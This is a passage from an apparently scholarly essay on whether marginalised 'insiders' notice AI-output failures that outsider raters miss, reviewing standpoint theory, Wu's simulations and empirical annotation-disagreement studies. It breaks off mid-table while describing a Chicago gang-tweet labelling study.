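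The step from evidence to concepts depends on consciousness-raising, in which people meet, compare their experiences and look for patterns. Toole likens it to professional training. When a doctor and a patient read the same medical file listing anxiety, a fast heartbeat and a flushed face, the patient will think of panic attacks, while the doctor infers high blood pressure. Similarly, someone who has the concept of colourism, unequal treatment according to shade of skin, may notice that light-skinned Black actresses get more roles and magazine covers than darker-skinned ones, while someone without the concept can look at the same covers and see nothing odd.

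A group can also talk itself into a bad concept, so the argument risks being circular. To tell which groups have reached an insight, we need to know which insights are correct, but the theory was supposed to tell us whom to ask about that. Ranking people by how oppressed they are doesn't help much. Wu mentions the awkward question of whether we should then go to the most oppressed people for the best knowledge. Toole and Tilton both acknowledge that it is hard to say who has achieved a standpoint, and leave the problem for later.

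A case that Walter and Mossner discuss shows the difficulty. Committed white supremacists who refuse to use integrated schools may feel ridiculed and excluded. Walter and Mossner answer that these people are not oppressed, because others have good reasons to reject their commitments. Most readers will agree, but we reach that verdict by moral judgement, not by consulting anybody's standpoint.

An independent check can break the circle. Tilton follows Wylie in treating where marginalisation helps as an empirical question. If a wheelchair user and an engineer disagree about the rucksack, they can load a chair and try it on a ramp. A dispute over whether a remark was demeaning has no comparable test, so the circle is harder to escape.

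Dror agrees that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression, but argues that this is only because they tend to have more evidence and more motivation, both of which other people can acquire. Dror imagines Jane, a white activist who has learned practically everything that anyone can learn about anti-Black racism in the United States without being Black. Jane doesn't know how it feels to be subjected to that racism. Dror argues that Jane is still at no general disadvantage in understanding how racism works, because the truth of most claims about how it works doesn't depend on anyone's feelings.

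Dror makes an exception for claims whose truth depends on how people feel, and Walter and Mossner think this exception applies to many claims. Under a 2006 European Union directive, behaviour of a sexual nature counts as harassment only if it is, for instance, intimidating, humiliating or offensive, which depends partly on how people experience it. Dror answers that once people report their feelings, everyone else can use the reports as evidence.

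In Dror's defense, I don't think this should trouble a developer who wants insiders on a panel. Others could learn what insiders know, but insiders have an advantage until they do. Jane has had years to study and has evidently used them well, whereas a crowdworker has only a few minutes for each item.

### Likelier to notice, better equipped, or alone in knowing

The term "standpoint theory" covers claims of quite different strength. On the weak version, insiders are more likely to notice certain things, but some outsiders will notice them too, and an outsider who looks harder may notice more than an insider. Narayan writes that critical insight into oppression is easier and more likely for those who live under it.

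On a middle version, insiders have concepts that outsiders lack, as with colourism. Looking harder at the magazine covers won't help, but learning the concept will. (Philosophers call it hermeneutical injustice when people suffer because their society lacks the concepts to make sense of their experience.)

The strong version of standpoint epistemology holds that outsiders cannot have the knowledge a standpoint brings. The philosopher of science Sharon Crasnow has described marginalisation as necessary but not sufficient for a standpoint's epistemic privilege. Collins wrote that Black women's "angle of vision" is unavailable to others, although in the same book she rejected the idea that only Black women can produce Black feminist thought. Harding explicitly denied that a person must belong to a group to achieve its standpoint.

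### Tilton's case against the strong version

Tilton calls the strong version the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. It holds that people in dominant positions cannot escape their ignorance of oppression they don't suffer, and that this ignorance extends to important matters, not just details. Standpoint theorists rarely state this outright, but Tilton shows that it follows from two claims many of them make: that only marginalised people can achieve the corresponding standpoint, and that anyone without that standpoint faces severe limits on what they can know.

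Kate Manne's book *Down Girl* (2018) shows how the thesis can lead a writer to narrow her subject. Manne set out to explain what keeps all women in their place, but concentrated on straight, white women who are not transgender because she thought her own position would make her "inevitably" get other women wrong.

Tilton's most direct argument is a comparison of two white American feminists of the 1970s. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller made the important argument that rape works as a means of social control, but she also drew on the racist myth that Black men are especially prone to rape. Angela Davis criticised her for this and explained that the myth also harms Black women by implying that they are promiscuous. Being white helps explain Brownmiller's mistake but did not make it unavoidable, since Gerda Lerner, who was also white, had described the same myth and its effect on Black women in 1972.

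Another objection concerns the source of the ignorance. Charles Mills, writing about what he called white ignorance, held that white people have often had an interest in not knowing about racial injustice and have worked to avoid finding out. He also said that some overcome this. On the strong version, however, the ignorance just comes with the position, so nobody is to blame for it. Tilton calls the thesis an excuse, because it lets people announce their limits and get credit for being self-aware without making the effort to learn anything.

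If the thesis were true, almost nobody could study how several kinds of oppression combine, either. Only people who suffer all of them could do it, and few such people hold university posts. A post would also bring them status and money, which by the same reasoning would start to limit what they could understand.

Tilton considers reserving standpoints for marginalised people while making weaker claims about the knowledge standpoints provide. If a standpoint adds only minor knowledge, it is hardly worth the struggle that theorists describe. If it adds important knowledge that others can reach by another route, then calling it a "standpoint" only identifies who had the insight. So Tilton rejects the idea that one must belong to a group to achieve its standpoint. Men can achieve a feminist standpoint, and white people a Black feminist one, if they start from the experiences of the people concerned,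 read their work, talk with them and question the usual stereotypes. They can also achieve a standpoint partially.

Tilton doesn't think this is easy. Mariana Ortega describes white feminists who read and cite some women of colour, mean well, and still misunderstand them without realising it. A rater who has just read a one-page briefing could easily make the same mistake.

The example of Lerner refutes the claim that outsiders can know nothing important, but it is weaker evidence that they can work things out alone. Lerner was editing a documentary history of Black women, and she credited those women with seeing the connection very clearly themselves. This fits Tilton's expectation that outsiders will mostly develop an understanding after insiders have begun it. The arguments about blame and university research are weaker because they show that believing the thesis has bad effects, not that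 it is false. Walter and Mossner make this objection too.

### A newer defence of the strong version

Walter and Mossner defend the more careful claim that outsiders can know a great deal about oppression, but not everything that insiders can. Suppose a man has learned that groping, catcalling and standing too close are usually harassment. He then sees someone's gaze linger a moment too long, and adds that to his list. Next he hears a senior woman tell a younger colleague, half joking, that with lips like hers she could get away with anything. Nobody laughs or complains. The remark might be a compliment, an advance, or a hint that looks count for more than work in this company, and he can't tell which from his list. Walter and Mossner argue that no list could cover every new case like this, and that people who have lived with harassment recognise the whole pattern by how it feels.

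Michael Hannon objected that a claim like this is either obviously false or trivial, since nobody fully shares another person's perspective. Walter and Mossner reply that Jane could still work out the theorems for herself if mathematicians stopped talking to her. But if Black people stopped telling her about racism, no amount of thought would make up for what she was missing, and she can't have the experiences herself.

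Walter and Mossner are right that a checklist won't cover every case. But this doesn't show that only first-hand experience can cover the rest, because people also learn from examples and correction. A vet learns to recognise pain in horses without a complete checklist and without having been a horse, though the comparison is imperfect because vets have felt pain themselves. Walter and Mossner's claim most needs an experiment in which insiders and well-trained outsiders judge unfamiliar cases, and they report none. They also concede that the difference between the weak and strong versions seems negligible for practical purposes.

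### What "cannot" has to mean

Saying that an overseer "cannot" recognise a failure without lived experience could mean that no outsider could ever learn to, or only that this outsider, looking at this output today, won't. In the second sense, someone who has never studied Portuguese cannot read a letter in Portuguese, though they could learn to. A standpoint gap requires only this second kind of inability, so Tilton's case against the strong version does not rule out such a gap.

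The weak version can explain why one rater misses a failure, but it explains less well why a whole panel would. A missing concept is a better explanation, because everyone who lacks it will tend to miss the same items, whereas a majority vote would correct many of the mistakes outsiders made through inattention alone. The strong version also predicts that no briefing will ever fully close the gap, so a developer who believed it would keep insiders on the panel however good the training became.

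### Wu's model of a group that others ignore

Wu used computer simulations to ask whether a group could gain an advantage simply because a more powerful group ignores its reports. The simulated agents are like doctors choosing between two drugs. They all know that drug A works half the time, but they don't know whether drug B works somewhat more often or somewhat less often. B is in fact better, and works, say, 60% of the time.

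Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is the better drug. In every round, doctors whose belief is above 0.5 prescribe B and the rest prescribe A. All the doctors share their results. The two groups differ only in that marginalised doctors take account of everyone's results, while dominant doctors take account only of their own group's.

The doctors revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the alternatives for B are 60% and 40%, a doctor who starts at 0.7 and sees B succeed once moves to

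$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.78$$

One failure would instead lower the belief to about 0.61, and three in a row would lower it to 0.41, at which point the doctor would switch to A. Since A works half the time whether or not B is better, prescribing A gives no evidence about B. If every doctor switches after a run of bad luck, the community will never learn that B is better, even if it is.

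Wu ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with between 3 and 18 agents. Some runs ended with everyone sure of B, some with everyone using A, and some with the marginalised group sure of B and the dominant group stuck on A. The reverse couldn't last, because marginalised doctors would keep hearing about the dominant group's successes with B. So the marginalised group was right more often, which follows almost directly from the set-up. It also learned faster.

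Except on easy problems, the marginalised group was right more often than a community of the same size in which everyone listened to everyone. When B starts badly, doctors who share everything tend to give up on it together. Dominant doctors who hear fewer results take longer to give up, so some are still prescribing B and the marginalised doctors can see its results improve. The dominant group does worse as a result, and the community as a whole reaches the truth less often and more slowly than it would if everyone listened.

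Wu also tried networks in which agents mostly had contacts within their own group. The marginalised group was still right more often, even with fewer contacts than the dominant group, though it often learned more slowly. When the dominant group discounted the marginalised group's results instead of ignoring them, both groups always reached the same belief. The marginalised group reached it sooner but was not right more often.

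Wu offers this as one way an advantage could arise, not necessarily the usual one. The marginalised group needs access to the dominant group's results, and a small group may do worse without it. The model also has just two groups and assumes that a drug that is better for one is better for the other. But AI advice that suits one group often doesn't suit another. For example, hanging a rucksack behind you is sensible if you are walking but dangerous if you are in a manual wheelchair.

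More importantly, none of these agents has lived experience. They run the same tests and reason in the same way. Wu points out that the model would also describe company scientists who read academic papers but keep their own findings secret, and those scientists aren't oppressed. Their advantage comes from the one-way flow of information, and the academics would share in it if the company published. So the model supports Dror's view that an advantage can be real and still be open to others. The doctors in the model also find out whether their patients recovered, but raters seldom get this kind of feedback. The rater who approved the rucksack never hears what happened on the ramp.

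## What disagreement between raters shows

Like raters, the researchers who study them seldom find out what happened after someone approved an answer. Most studies of whether insiders notice things that outsiders miss therefore compare the labels that the two groups give the same items.

Suppose two raters, Anna and Ben, read the parish newsletter that wishes everyone a fun-filled Good Friday. Anna approves it and Ben flags it. Anna may have made an error, such as skimming the line and thinking it said Easter Monday. Or both may know that the day marks the crucifixion, but Anna doesn't mind a cheerful greeting. That is a difference in taste, which here includes moral and political values as well as what a person finds upsetting. Or they may differ in knowledge, because Ben knows what the day is for and Anna doesn't.

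A developer should respond differently in each case. If Anna made a slip, more labels and a majority vote will usually correct it. If she and Ben differ in taste, no number of votes will show who is right, and the developer has to decide whose taste the system should follow. If Ben knows something that Anna doesn't, the developer should side with Ben, no matter how many other people approved the newsletter.

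As with the memorial table, we can't tell the reason from the labels alone. Showing Anna the newsletter again a week later would help identify a slip, and telling her what Good Friday is would help separate taste from knowledge. Most rating studies do neither, so their conclusions depend heavily on what the researchers assume about the task.

### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

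*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset builders should decide in advance which of two kinds of annotation they want. In *descriptive* annotation, raters give their own opinions, and the labels work like survey responses. In *prescriptive* annotation, raters apply a written rule, so a disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. A sociologist studying how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Many datasets come from instructions that don't clearly ask for either, and Röttger and colleagues think such datasets serve neither purpose well.

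They illustrated the difference with an experiment in which 60 people, randomly divided into three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition.

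| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 74% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 73% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. Asking about criteria made no difference by itself. The detailed guidelines produced the agreement, which suggests that carelessness caused little of the disagreement in the other groups.

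But the standpoint gap can move from the raters to whoever writes their guidelines. Twenty raters could follow a rulebook on seating plans perfectly and all put the extra guest at the memorial table, if whoever wrote it had never heard of such a table. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writing guidelines takes knowledge of the subject, and that the process can neglect minority beliefs when marginalised people have no part in it.

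Neither paradigm clearly accounts for knowledge that only some raters have. A descriptive survey would record Anna's approval as her belief about the newsletter, although she might withdraw it once she learned what Good Friday is. A prescriptive project whose rules didn't mention religious holidays would treat Ben's objection as a mistake.

### Perspectivism and what it leaves open

Perspectivism holds that on some tasks raters' differing labels are legitimate, and that researchers should keep them instead of treating them as errors. Some perspectivists train models on the full distribution of labels, so that a model learns, for example, that 70% of people objected to something. Others train a model to predict each rater's labels separately.

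*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) gives a good reason for this change. Researchers often call a rater biased when the rater's labels are far from the average. In statistics, "biased" only describes that distance, but it can easily sound like an accusation of prejudice. If the rater belongs to the community that a post is about and knows the context better than the other raters, the average may be the prejudiced judgement.

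Raters also disagree about subjects that aren't sensitive. People who label photographs disagree about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. Venezuelan workers appeared to mislabel images because the Spanish translations of some English words cover a slightly different set of objects. The workers knew their own language, so a researcher who discarded their labels as careless would have misunderstood the problem.

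But Fleisig and colleagues find several weaknesses in perspectivist work. If researchers want to keep every sincere opinion, they can no longer use disagreement with the majority to spot people who click at random. They could instead include control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, or check whether raters agree with their own earlier answers. Researchers also tend not to state which disagreements they would accept. A painting of a bird can reasonably get the label "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". This is much harder to decide for hate speech, because people disagree about which labels are reasonable.

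Fleisig and colleagues, who count lived experience as a form of expertise, suggest that projects choose openly between a more democratic and a more expert-driven way of collecting labels. Everyone's opinion matters when a community sets its own norms, but nobody would ask people without medical training to label data that needs medical knowledge. Choosing openly seems more useful than a general policy of keeping every label, because even the newsletter raises both kinds of question. The parishioners should decide among themselves whether parish newsletters ought to be solemn, but a churchgoer can probably predict better than Anna whether this one will upset them.

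### Recognising racism and taking offence

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that there is a right answer to whether a statement expresses sexism, racism or a similar prejudice. They think research on hate speech has confused this question with how much the statement offends the person reading it. For example, an American and a European can both see that someone is burning an American flag, but the American is more likely to take offence.

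Cercas Curry and colleagues start from the claim that stereotypes are collective. A culture's stereotypes about women exist whether or not a particular reader believes or minds them, and researchers can catalogue them. So whether a statement relies on one is a matter of fact at a given time and place. If raters disagree, some of them have failed to recognise the stereotype, and Cercas Curry and colleagues say that the ability to recognise stereotypes comes from lived experience. They recommend recruiting people with the relevant experience, letting other raters say that they lack it, and not giving conflicting answers equal weight.

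The distinction between prejudice and offence is convincing and easy to apply, since a form can include a separate question for each. A rater may recognize "women need to be protected" as a stereotype without feeling insulted by it. Another may be offended by a post full of swearing that contains no stereotype.

The existence of a right answer does not by itself show that raters need lived experience to find it. If researchers can catalogue stereotypes, outsiders can presumably study the catalogue. Cercas Curry and colleagues reply that no guidelines can make up for a lifetime of experience. They cite Sandra Harding's work on standpoint theory for the view that raters are largely competent only within their own experience, regardless of training, but Harding's own claim is weaker.

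It can also be hard to tell whether a rater failed to recognise a prejudice or was unwilling to name it. Cercas Curry and colleagues point out that people don't like to label a statement as prejudiced when they agree with it, and that some raters may recognise racism but ignore it for political reasons. *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, which collected judgements on 400 assertions about women, found a strong relationship between whether people agreed with an assertion and whether they judged it hateful. Assertions counted as hateful only when people tended to disagree with them, and women and men judged the extreme cases alike. A man who approves a sexist claim may not have noticed the stereotype, or he may have noticed it and think it is true. Teaching him about stereotypes would help if he hadn't noticed it, but probably not if he believes it.

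### Small differences between groups and large ones within them

Cercas Curry and colleagues cite only one experimental result as evidence of a difference in competence. They say that *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) showed that white raters were "far less competent" than Black raters at identifying anti-Black racism, but the original result is weaker than that.

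Larimore and colleagues used keywords to find 5,188 tweets about Black Americans and collected ratings of their "racial sentiment" on a seven-point scale from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive). The 291 raters came from a crowdwork platform and two university classes, and at least five people rated each tweet. White raters' scores averaged only 0.071 points higher than those of other raters. Larimore and colleagues call this limited support for a difference and say the difference may not affect the ratings substantially.

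The differences were much larger on some subjects. The researchers identified 12 topics using a statistical model that groups words that tend to occur together. For seven of these topics, the gap between white raters and the others changed with how much of the topic the tweet contained. One tweet was about a meeting called after police had detained an African American man who was cleaning outside his own home. White raters gave it an average of 2.0, or moderately positive, while the others gave it 0.4, close to neutral. White raters also gave an average of 2 to a quotation from Martin Luther King about forgiveness, offered as a thought for Lent, while the others gave it 0. The order was reversed for a tweet by a white person about trying to fight white supremacy, which white raters gave an average of 0 and the others gave 2.

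Larimore and colleagues chose these examples from among the tweets with the most disagreement, so the examples illustrate large gaps but provide little evidence of how common they are. Still, we would expect a small average difference if insiders and outsiders differed only on items that contain a cue. If they differed by 1.6 points on one tweet in twenty and agreed on the rest, the average difference would be 0.08.

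The study does not show which raters were right, because the scale measured how positive a tweet seemed, and a tweet about a public meeting has no agreed correct score. One rater may be thinking of the arrest and another of the town's attempt to make amends. Larimore and colleagues also had too few people to compare white raters with Black raters, so they compared white raters with everyone else, a group that included Asian and Latino raters and people who had selected more than one race.

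A newer dataset has far more ratings per item. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited people from 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The main analysis used 637 of these people, who judged 1,000 images together with the prompts that had produced them. Each image received ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups. The researchers favoured images on which earlier raters, trained in safety policy, had disagreed.

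When raters scored how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, the largest difference between ethnic groups, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. These differences are real but modest, even though the images were chosen because they divide people.

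Raters also said how harmful *other people* would find each image, and the figures for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53. How other people react is a matter of fact. The groups differed less on that question than on their own reactions, so at least part of the original difference was probably one of taste. But "other people" is vague, and asking how a specific group would react might have given a different result.

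Low agreement is normal for this kind of work. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports Krippendorff's alpha for five datasets. It ranged from 0.24 for the safety of chatbot conversations to 0.44 for politeness, and was 0.29 for conversations between doctors and patients. Belonging to the same group doesn't seem to make raters agree much more. In the study by Larimore and colleagues, alpha was 0.44 among the white raters and 0.34 among the others.

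Martinez (2024), in *Analytic Racecraft*, examined disagreement within groups directly, in three studies where a total of 1,211 people rated how racist they found a series of anti-immigrant tweets. The first study recruited 368 Black, Latino and white people living in the United States, who rated every tweet three times on a scale from 1 to 9 (Dolan, 2025, *Is psychology getting race wrong?*). Martinez removed people whose answers were unreliable, which left 306, so careless errors explain little of the remaining disagreement.

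White participants rated the tweets as less racist on average than Black and Latino participants, but people disagreed as much within each racial group as across the whole sample. They agreed mainly that aggressive language made a tweet more racist. Political ideology explained some of the disagreement, as did beliefs about whether racial disparities come from discrimination or from lack of effort. Many people also ranked the tweets in different orders, so they disagreed about more than how high to score tweets overall.

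Martinez concludes that averages create an illusion of cohesive racial groups. This is a fair reason not to treat any one member as a spokesperson, but the finding is compatible with a substantial difference in knowledge between groups. If 70% of insiders and 40% of outsiders would flag a certain bad answer, two random insiders will disagree about it 42% of the time, and two random outsiders 48% of the time. Two people drawn at random from an equal mix of both groups will disagree about 50% of the time. A researcher who saw only these disagreement rates could easily think that group membership hardly mattered, although insiders are almost twice as likely to flag the answer.

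Some disagreements seem to reflect raters' politics rather than their ability to recognize racism. In *Hashtags as signals of political identity*, political orientation predicted whether people saw tweets as racist or offensive better than any other demographic factor did. People on the left found tweets marked #AllLivesMatter more racist than those marked #BlackLivesMatter, and people on the right found the opposite. If one side were just better at noticing racism, the order probably wouldn't reverse.

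### When insiders object less than outsiders

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that whether insiders object more than outsiders depends on the group. In the study, 828 people gave about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. The posts came from a collection of machine-written text, and many had an invented conversation around them. Each post received six ratings, half from members of the group it was about and half from other people. The raters judged whether the post would be toxic *to that group*, which is more a question of knowledge than of personal taste.

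Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Asian people, but higher ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when only insiders find a post toxic, and "amplified harm" when only outsiders do. Amplified harm was more common overall. So a company that relied on outsiders would miss some insults and also remove posts that insiders consider harmless.

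Some of the 27.5% disagreement is probably due to chance, because each side had three raters and two random trios from the same group would often disagree. If 30% of a group would call a post toxic, the majority verdicts of two such trios would differ about a third of the time. The differences in ratings between insiders and outsiders were still statistically significant, though small for posts about Latino and Mexican people.

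The added conversations also give a hint about why insiders and outsiders disagreed. If the main reason was that the posts lacked context, the conversations should have brought them closer together. They did for posts about Asian and Black people, but disagreement increased for posts about the other six groups.

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked raters about their experience of toxic content instead of inferring it from group membership. In their survey, 17,280 people each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five raters for each of the 107,620 comments. About 29% of the raters said they had been the target of toxic content, and 77% said they had witnessed it.

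With other characteristics held constant, having been a target of toxic content multiplied the odds of calling a comment toxic by 1.48, while having witnessed it multiplied them by 0.78. Someone who would otherwise have a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic would have a 39% chance after being a target and a 25% chance after being a witness. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets may empathise with other victims and that witnesses may have become desensitised. However, raters answered the questions about their experience after rating the comments, so what they had just read may have influenced their answers.

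Targets may have recognised attacks that others missed, or they may have been quicker to call a borderline comment toxic. In the same survey, people who called religion very important in their lives had 1.84 times the odds of calling a comment toxic compared with people who called it unimportant, a larger difference than the one for targets. These numbers alone don't justify treating the targets' extra flags as insight and the religious raters' extra flags as prudishness, or the reverse.

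### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, has terms for these two possibilities. *Sensitivity* is how well a rater tells bad items from good ones. The *threshold* is how bad an item has to seem before the rater calls it bad.

Imagine that every item gives a rater an impression of badness, which we can represent as a number. Bad items make a worse impression on average, but impressions vary, so the two sets of numbers form overlapping bell curves. In the simplest version the curves have the same width. The rater flags every item whose number is above the threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

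$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of bad items that the rater flags, $F$ is the share of good items that the rater flags, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28.

Suppose a group of outsiders flags 40% of bad items and 10% of good ones. Their sensitivity is −0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.03. Now compare them with two imaginary groups of insiders:

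| Group | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Threshold, in standard deviations above the average good item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| Stricter insiders | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| More discerning insiders | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 1.28 |

Both groups of insiders catch 70% of the bad items. But the stricter insiders do this only by flagging three times as many good items, and they are hardly better than the outsiders at telling good items from bad. The more discerning insiders catch the additional bad items without flagging more good ones.

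To catch more bad answers, a developer could tell the outsiders to flag anything doubtful instead of relying on the stricter insiders. If this lowered the outsiders' threshold to 0.52, they would catch 69% of the bad items and wrongly flag 30% of the good ones. But no such instruction would make them match the more discerning insiders. The outsiders would need to learn to tell good answers from bad ones more accurately, or the developer would need to ask other people.

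Raters may have a low threshold for reasons other than taste. At the veterans' dinner, an outsider who thought it slightly more likely that the small table was a memorial would have chosen correctly without knowing any more about such tables. People who have been harassed may flag doubtful comments because they know how much harm a missed one can do. The consequences of flagging matter too. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged whether an outfit fitted a description or, using the same description, whether it broke a dress code. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it fitted the description, presumably because breaking a rule can lead to punishment.

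### Judging without an answer key

To calculate sensitivity, a researcher has to know which items are bad. Most rating studies have no independent criterion for this. They report how often each group objects, which counts both correct flags and false alarms, so researchers cannot tell whether a group that objects more is more discerning or stricter.

If 20 of 100 items are bad, the outsiders in the table would flag 16 items in total and the more discerning insiders would flag 22. A third group that caught 50% of the bad items and wrongly flagged 15% of the good ones would also flag 22, but its sensitivity would be 1.04, practically the same as the outsiders'. A researcher who knew only the totals could not tell whether a group that flagged six more items than the outsiders was more perceptive or slightly stricter. Seeing which items each group had flagged would help only if someone could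 tell which items were actually bad.

A more elaborate statistical model doesn't remove the difficulty. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, analysed a collection of 50,000 social media comments with 10,000 raters, who had answered ten questions about each comment. Their model estimates the chance that a rater chooses one answer over the next milder one:

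$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the hatefulness of the comment and $\alpha$ is the severity of the rater, who gives fewer high ratings as $\alpha$ rises. The other terms allow for the fact that some questions and answers are more extreme than others: few comments call for genocide, while many are disrespectful. (What Sachdeva and colleagues call sensitivity is a low $\alpha$, which corresponds to a low threshold in signal detection theory.)

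Sachdeva and colleagues found that people tend to be more inclined to see hate in comments about their own group. For the typical Black rater, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when it targeted white people, after adjusting for how hateful the comments were. For the typical white rater, the figure was 0.97. In a further analysis, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were all significantly more inclined to see hate in comments about their own race. Sachdeva and colleagues consider extra readiness to flag comments desirable when it protects marginalised people, and reject it when it supports white supremacy. Many readers will agree, but this is a moral judgement that doesn't follow from the model.

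The model also estimates how hateful a comment is from the same raters whose severity it measures. If nine raters in ten don't recognise a coded insult, the model will assign the comment a low hatefulness score and the tenth rater an unusually low threshold, even though only that rater understood the comment. The ratings would look the same if the tenth rater had objected because of a misreading.

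Researchers sometimes treat one set of people's judgments as the correct answers when evaluating another's. For example, in *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people from a range of backgrounds to rate each of 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. They discarded 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, so one can calculate how often a group of raters flags conversations that the expert considered unsafe. However, this measures agreement with the expert, who could also have a standpoint gap.

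*ModelCitizens* instead treats insiders' labels as correct. This is reasonable for a question about what would be toxic to the insiders' own group, but it makes insiders right by definition. If the researchers had kept the same ratings but treated the outsiders' labels as correct, every case of missed harm would have counted as a false alarm by the insiders, and every case of amplified harm would have counted as harm that the insiders missed.

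It is better to check raters against a standard that doesn't depend on their ratings. *The Marley Hypothesis* tested whether people perceive less racism when they know less about its history. White students from a midwestern American university and Black students from two historically Black universities judged whether statements about past racism were fact or fiction, and rated how much racism they perceived in various incidents and in society. The white students were worse at telling true history from false, which statistically accounted for part of the gap in how much racism the two groups perceived. Because the history answers could be checked against historical records, that result reflects a difference in sensitivity and can't be explained by a general readiness to say yes.

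That answer key covers history, though, and doesn't show whether a particular incident was racist. The link between the two is also a correlation, so something else, such as what people learned at home, could explain both. Since people can learn history from books, the result somewhat supports the idea that outsiders could close part of the gap by studying.

For other kinds of output, researchers could find a criterion more directly. They could send a batch of parish newsletters to a few hundred parishioners and count the complaints about each, then show the same newsletters to new insiders and outsiders and compare the two groups' correct flags and false alarms.

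## People with experience compared with trained outsiders, crowds and clinicians

A developer who wants to test raters against parishioners' complaints first has to choose them. The usual advice is to find experts, but people use that word for at least three things. A *credential* is a qualification that an institution vouches for, such as a medical degree. *Training on the task* is instruction and practice in a particular labelling job. *Lived experience* comes from having been in the situation.

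An occupational therapist has a credential relevant to the rucksack advice. A crowdworker who has spent two weeks learning the developer's safety rules has training on the task, and someone who has used a manual wheelchair for years has lived experience. A therapist who uses a wheelchair and also works as a rater would have all three. In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) count lived experience as a source of expertise alongside professional experience, and point out that it doesn't always match demographic categories.

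Expertise can also make a rater worse at a particular task. Díaz and colleagues describe earlier research in which people decided whether a text stated a medical relation, for instance that a drug treats a disease. Medical experts were more likely than other people to find relations that the text did not state, because they already knew the relations were true.

Researchers have rarely compared groups that differ in only one kind of expertise, so it is often unclear which kind produced a difference.

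### Gang-related posts in Chicago

In the late 2010s, researchers at Columbia University were building software to detect aggression and grief in Twitter posts by young people with ties to Chicago gangs. They hoped social and outreach workers could use it to step in before an online quarrel turned violent. The posts were full of local slang, emojis and references to local events, so the researchers hired people who knew the neighbourhoods.

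Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, describe the work of two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs. The men did not see their knowledge as expertise. They found it hard to tell which parts were common knowledge, and often left important things out of their explanations. To bring out what was missing, the researchers had them label posts together with people who didn't know the neighbourhoods. A developer who asks insiders to write guidelines for raters may well have the same problem.

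The men then interpreted 185 tweets. They explained that an emoji of clapping hands can refer to shooting someone, and that a gang member who calls his marijuana by a dead rival's name is boasting of having killed him. They also prevented false alarms, for example by recognising that a post that seemed to be about a real killing was quoting lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk.

Social work students learned some of these cues well enough to use them on new posts. One student worked out, partly from the clapping hands and the word "lacking", that a post was a warning not to go about unarmed, although neither man had interpreted that post. The men sometimes contradicted each other, and Frey and colleagues doubt that every post has one right reading.

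Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), compared two insiders with two trained outsiders on 1,851 tweets that contained images. One insider was a man in his early twenties from the community, and the other was a woman in her late twenties who did outreach work for a violence prevention organisation. Both were African American. The outsiders were women in their early twenties who were studying for a master's degree in social work, one African American and one white. The students' training had five steps:

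1. An overview of the area, based partly on what local experts had explained, which covered its geography, the rivalries between gangs, and figures on violence.
2. An introduction to the rater's role, including the ethics of studying these young people's posts and the students' own relation to them.
3. A tutorial on the software and the labelling method. For each post, the students wrote down a first interpretation, then studied the author, the author's contacts and the local context before choosing a label.
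4. A week spent observing 20 Twitter users, and a meeting about what the students might have missed.
5. Practice on 100 posts, with feedback from an experienced annotator.

The insiders learned how to use the software but received no definitions of the labels, because Patton and colleagues wanted to find out how people from the community would apply them. The four raters used the labels on the following shares of the tweets:

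| Rater | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
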